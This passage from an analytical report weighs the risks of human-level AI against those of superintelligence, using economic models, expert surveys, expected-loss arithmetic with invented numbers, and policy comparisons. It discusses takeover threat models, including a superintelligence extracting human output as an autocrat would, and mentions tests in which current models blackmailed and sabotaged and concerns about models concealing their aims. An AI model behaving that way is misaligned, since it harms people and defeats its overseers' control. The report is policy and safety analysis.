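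If people face a single superintelligence and can't leave, Thompson expects it to behave like a rational autocrat who takes only part of what people produce so that they keep producing. Here is a simple example with invented numbers. People make 100 units of goods a year. The AI can seize all 100 once, after which people make only what they need to survive, or it can take 40 every year. If it values each year's income at 90% of the year before, the yearly takings are worth

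40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400

so it taxes people instead of ruining them. If it values each year's income at only 50% of the year before, the takings are worth 80 and it seizes everything. Thompson argues that people have some protection even against an AI with no long-term stake in them. It can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so if people refuse to produce more than they need, it may have to pay in advance.

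On this account, the worst outcome requires three conditions: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is short-sighted. The first two are linked, since an AI strong enough to ignore punishment would probably also be strong enough to stop people from leaving.

Thompson's argument also assumes that people produce something the AI wants and can't produce more efficiently itself. Suppose it could use the same land for its own robots and get 60 units a year. At the same 90%, that would be worth 600, and people would be in the way. Barnett raised the same difficulty about wages, with an employer in place of the superintelligence. Where Thompson's argument succeeds, it gives a reason to doubt extinction, but billions of people still end up under a ruler they can't remove, which this report counts as mass harm.

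### How good is the evidence?

Each danger has some support from measurement, experiments, history and deduction, but in very different amounts.

| Kind of evidence | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Payroll records, unemployment data, counts of cyberattacks | Only the speed at which present AI is improving |
| Experiments on present models | Laboratory trials with beginners, tests of cheating among agents | Blackmail and sabotage tests on much weaker systems |
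| Historical analogy | Handloom weavers, oil states, secret police | Space probes, failed defences in war |
| Deduction | Models of wages when machines can do most tasks | Instrumental convergence, Thompson's model of theft and trade |

Direct measurement is the best of these, but the harm it has shown so far falls far short of mass harm. People therefore have to extrapolate to assess either danger, though much further for superintelligence.

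Nobody can measure a superintelligence before one exists, so waiting for direct evidence could mean waiting until it is too late. That is a fair reason to accept indirect evidence, but it doesn't justify accepting just any frightening story, since people could make the same argument about many disasters that will never happen.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, usefully suggest asking for separate evidence at every step of the argument. A model that blackmails an executive in a test is some evidence that AI can develop harmful aims, but not that AI could win a war. Extinction also needs more explanation than a terrible disaster, because people live in many scattered places and some of them could adapt. They add that a loss of control doesn't require AI to surpass people at everything, so some of this evidence also bears on human-level AI.

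People who disagree about these dangers mostly disagree about the future, not about what AI does now. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. They looked for the root of each disagreement, the difference that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

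| Root of the disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Guests on one podcast are an unrepresentative sample, and language models sorted the disagreements. But if the pattern is right, better evidence could narrow both disputes. The pattern also counts against El Louadi's sharp distinction between observable job losses and speculative superintelligence, because nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs concerned forecasts.

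### Multiplying the chance by the harm

One way to compare a likelier disaster with a worse one is to calculate the expected loss:

expected deaths = chance of the disaster × deaths if it happens

The probabilities below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Disaster | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused with human-level AI | 10% | 100 million | 10 million |
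| Extinction caused by superintelligence | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| Extinction caused by superintelligence | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

The expected harm from superintelligence is eight times that from human-level AI if superintelligence has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but slightly lower if the chance is 0.1%. The ranking changes at 0.125%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance for an event with no precedent.

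Counting future generations could settle which danger is greater. Suppose 100 billion more people would live if humanity survived. If we count them along with people alive today, a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 108 million lives, and superintelligence remains the greater danger unless that chance falls below about 0.009%. This is roughly why Karnofsky cares about dangers that could matter for billions of years.

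Some philosophers reject this step because they think a person who never exists has lost nothing. The step also makes the answer depend on very small probabilities. With a trillion future people, a chance of one in 100,000 would match the 10 million deaths, and no evidence about AI is precise enough to distinguish that chance from one in ten million. Smaller disasters can also affect the distant future. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent might spoil the lives of many generations without killing most people alive now.

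The expected loss can be large even when the probability is uncertain. If the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is 0.505%, and the expected loss is about 40 million deaths. The higher figure accounts for almost all of that. Poor estimates alone therefore don't justify ignoring a danger, but taking one alarming guess seriously can also inflate the total. It is sensible to use the calculation to see which assumptions change the answer, but not as a forecast.

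Comparing expected losses also leaves out how much each danger can be reduced for the same money. Suppose one programme cuts the 10% chance of the smaller catastrophe by a fifth, to 8%, which saves an expected 2 million lives. Another programme of the same cost cuts the 1% chance of extinction by a hundredth, to 0.99%, which saves an expected 800,000. The first is the better use of money even though extinction has the larger expected loss. Nobody has good figures for how much either kind of work achieves.

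### What experts think

The largest recent attempt to rank AI's dangers, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their minds. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They considered one future in which governments and companies took no further measures against AI's risks, and another in which both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

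| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no further measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

In the survey, inequality and unemployment had an estimated 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical measures, slightly more than misalignment. This doesn't show that job losses are the greater danger, because a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. An economic shock could therefore qualify without making anyone destitute.

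The top grade also had no upper limit. An expert who expected 2 million deaths and one who expected human extinction would both have chosen "catastrophic", so the grades can't reflect the main reason for putting superintelligence first, which is the risk of extinction. The experts considered only the years to 2030 and answered before most of the recent evidence of faster progress appeared. "Dangerous capabilities" covered both human misuse and misaligned AI, so that category can't be assigned to either side of the comparison.

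The survey is more useful as evidence that experts see serious dangers besides takeover. When all respondents could pick three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose concentration of power. No risk was chosen by close to a majority.

Estimates of extinction or similar catastrophes differ much more. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Bales and colleagues report one philosopher's estimate of more than 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2070. They also describe pessimists who treat extinction as the default outcome and sceptics who doubt that the danger is anywhere near 10%. In the example above, a 3% chance would be 24 times the level at which superintelligence becomes the greater danger. The answer is less clear for the next few years. Tournament estimates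 for an AI disaster that kills around 800 million people by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%.

If these figures are right, superintelligence is the greater danger over the century. But there is reason to doubt them, because most are several years old and the forecasters had no comparable event to learn from.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics object more to the attention superintelligence receives than to its ranking as a danger. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. El Louadi goes further, arguing that talk of extinction diverts public money and attention while a few companies gain control of computing power. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to *Nature*, takes its name from the opposing principle that a large enough harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

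Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people care less about the problems AI causes now (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

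Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which they rated as more likely than extinction throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the only sign that the reading distracted them from those harms. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

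This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said straight after reading a few headlines, not what newspapers print, what foundations fund or which bills a parliament has time to debate, where one subject is most likely to crowd out another. El Louadi's claim about money and political attention could still be true, though he offers no comparable test of it.

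### Which policies help with which danger?

The two dangers compete for attention only when reducing one doesn't reduce the other or makes it worse. The judgements below are rough, and several could change with the details of design.

| Policy | Harm from human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on the computing power used to train and run AI | Helps | Helps |
| Liability for damage by highly autonomous AI | Helps | Helps |
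| Independent inspection and incident reporting | Helps | Helps |
| Income support paid for by taxing capital | Helps | Little effect |
| Legal limits on surveillance | Helps | Little effect |
| Research on controlling AI far beyond human ability | Little effect | Helps |
| Making AI more obedient to whoever runs it | Makes coercion easier | Helps prevent misalignment |
| One government-run project in place of competing companies | Makes coercion easier | May slow the race |
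| Releasing the best models for anyone to download | Spreads power, but also helps attackers | Makes development harder to stop |
| A pause just before superintelligence | Gives displacement more time | Gives safety research more time |

Aguirre proposes several policies that would help with the dangers of both human-level AI and superintelligence. He wants hard caps on the computation used to train AI and to run it. A cap on training would make superintelligence harder to build, and a cap on running would reduce how many copies of a human-level AI could operate. He thinks governments could enforce both caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which could have limits built into them. He would also hold developers strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, for harm from AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of more limited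 systems would get some protection from this liability.

Aguirre's alternative is "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties. It would be a strong safeguard against takeover but a weaker one against coercion. A system that reads millions of messages and flags critics of the government needs little autonomy, since an official can give it every order. To prevent such coercion, caps would have to be tight enough to limit how many systems a state could run, or separate laws would have to limit what it could do with them.

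Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. A licence that only three companies could afford, for instance, would give those companies and their governments more power over everyone else. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, and they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. Backup systems and emergency payments would help after a cyberattack on a benefits office but would do little against an AI that could defeat every attempt to recover, so resilience mostly protects against harm from AI short of superintelligence.

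Independent inspection is easier to support because it is useful whether Yudkowsky or Narayanan is right. Inspectors who could read the records of agents inside AI companies might catch a hidden loyalty, a careless hacking test or early signs that a model was concealing its aims. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey assigned most of the responsibility for AI's risks to developers of general-purpose AI and governments, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. Inspection would at least give users and the public some way to find out what developers and governments were doing.

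A pause is the hardest case, because AI would continue to displace workers during it. The governments that imposed the pause could offset much of the harm by taxing AI profits and supporting displaced workers throughout.
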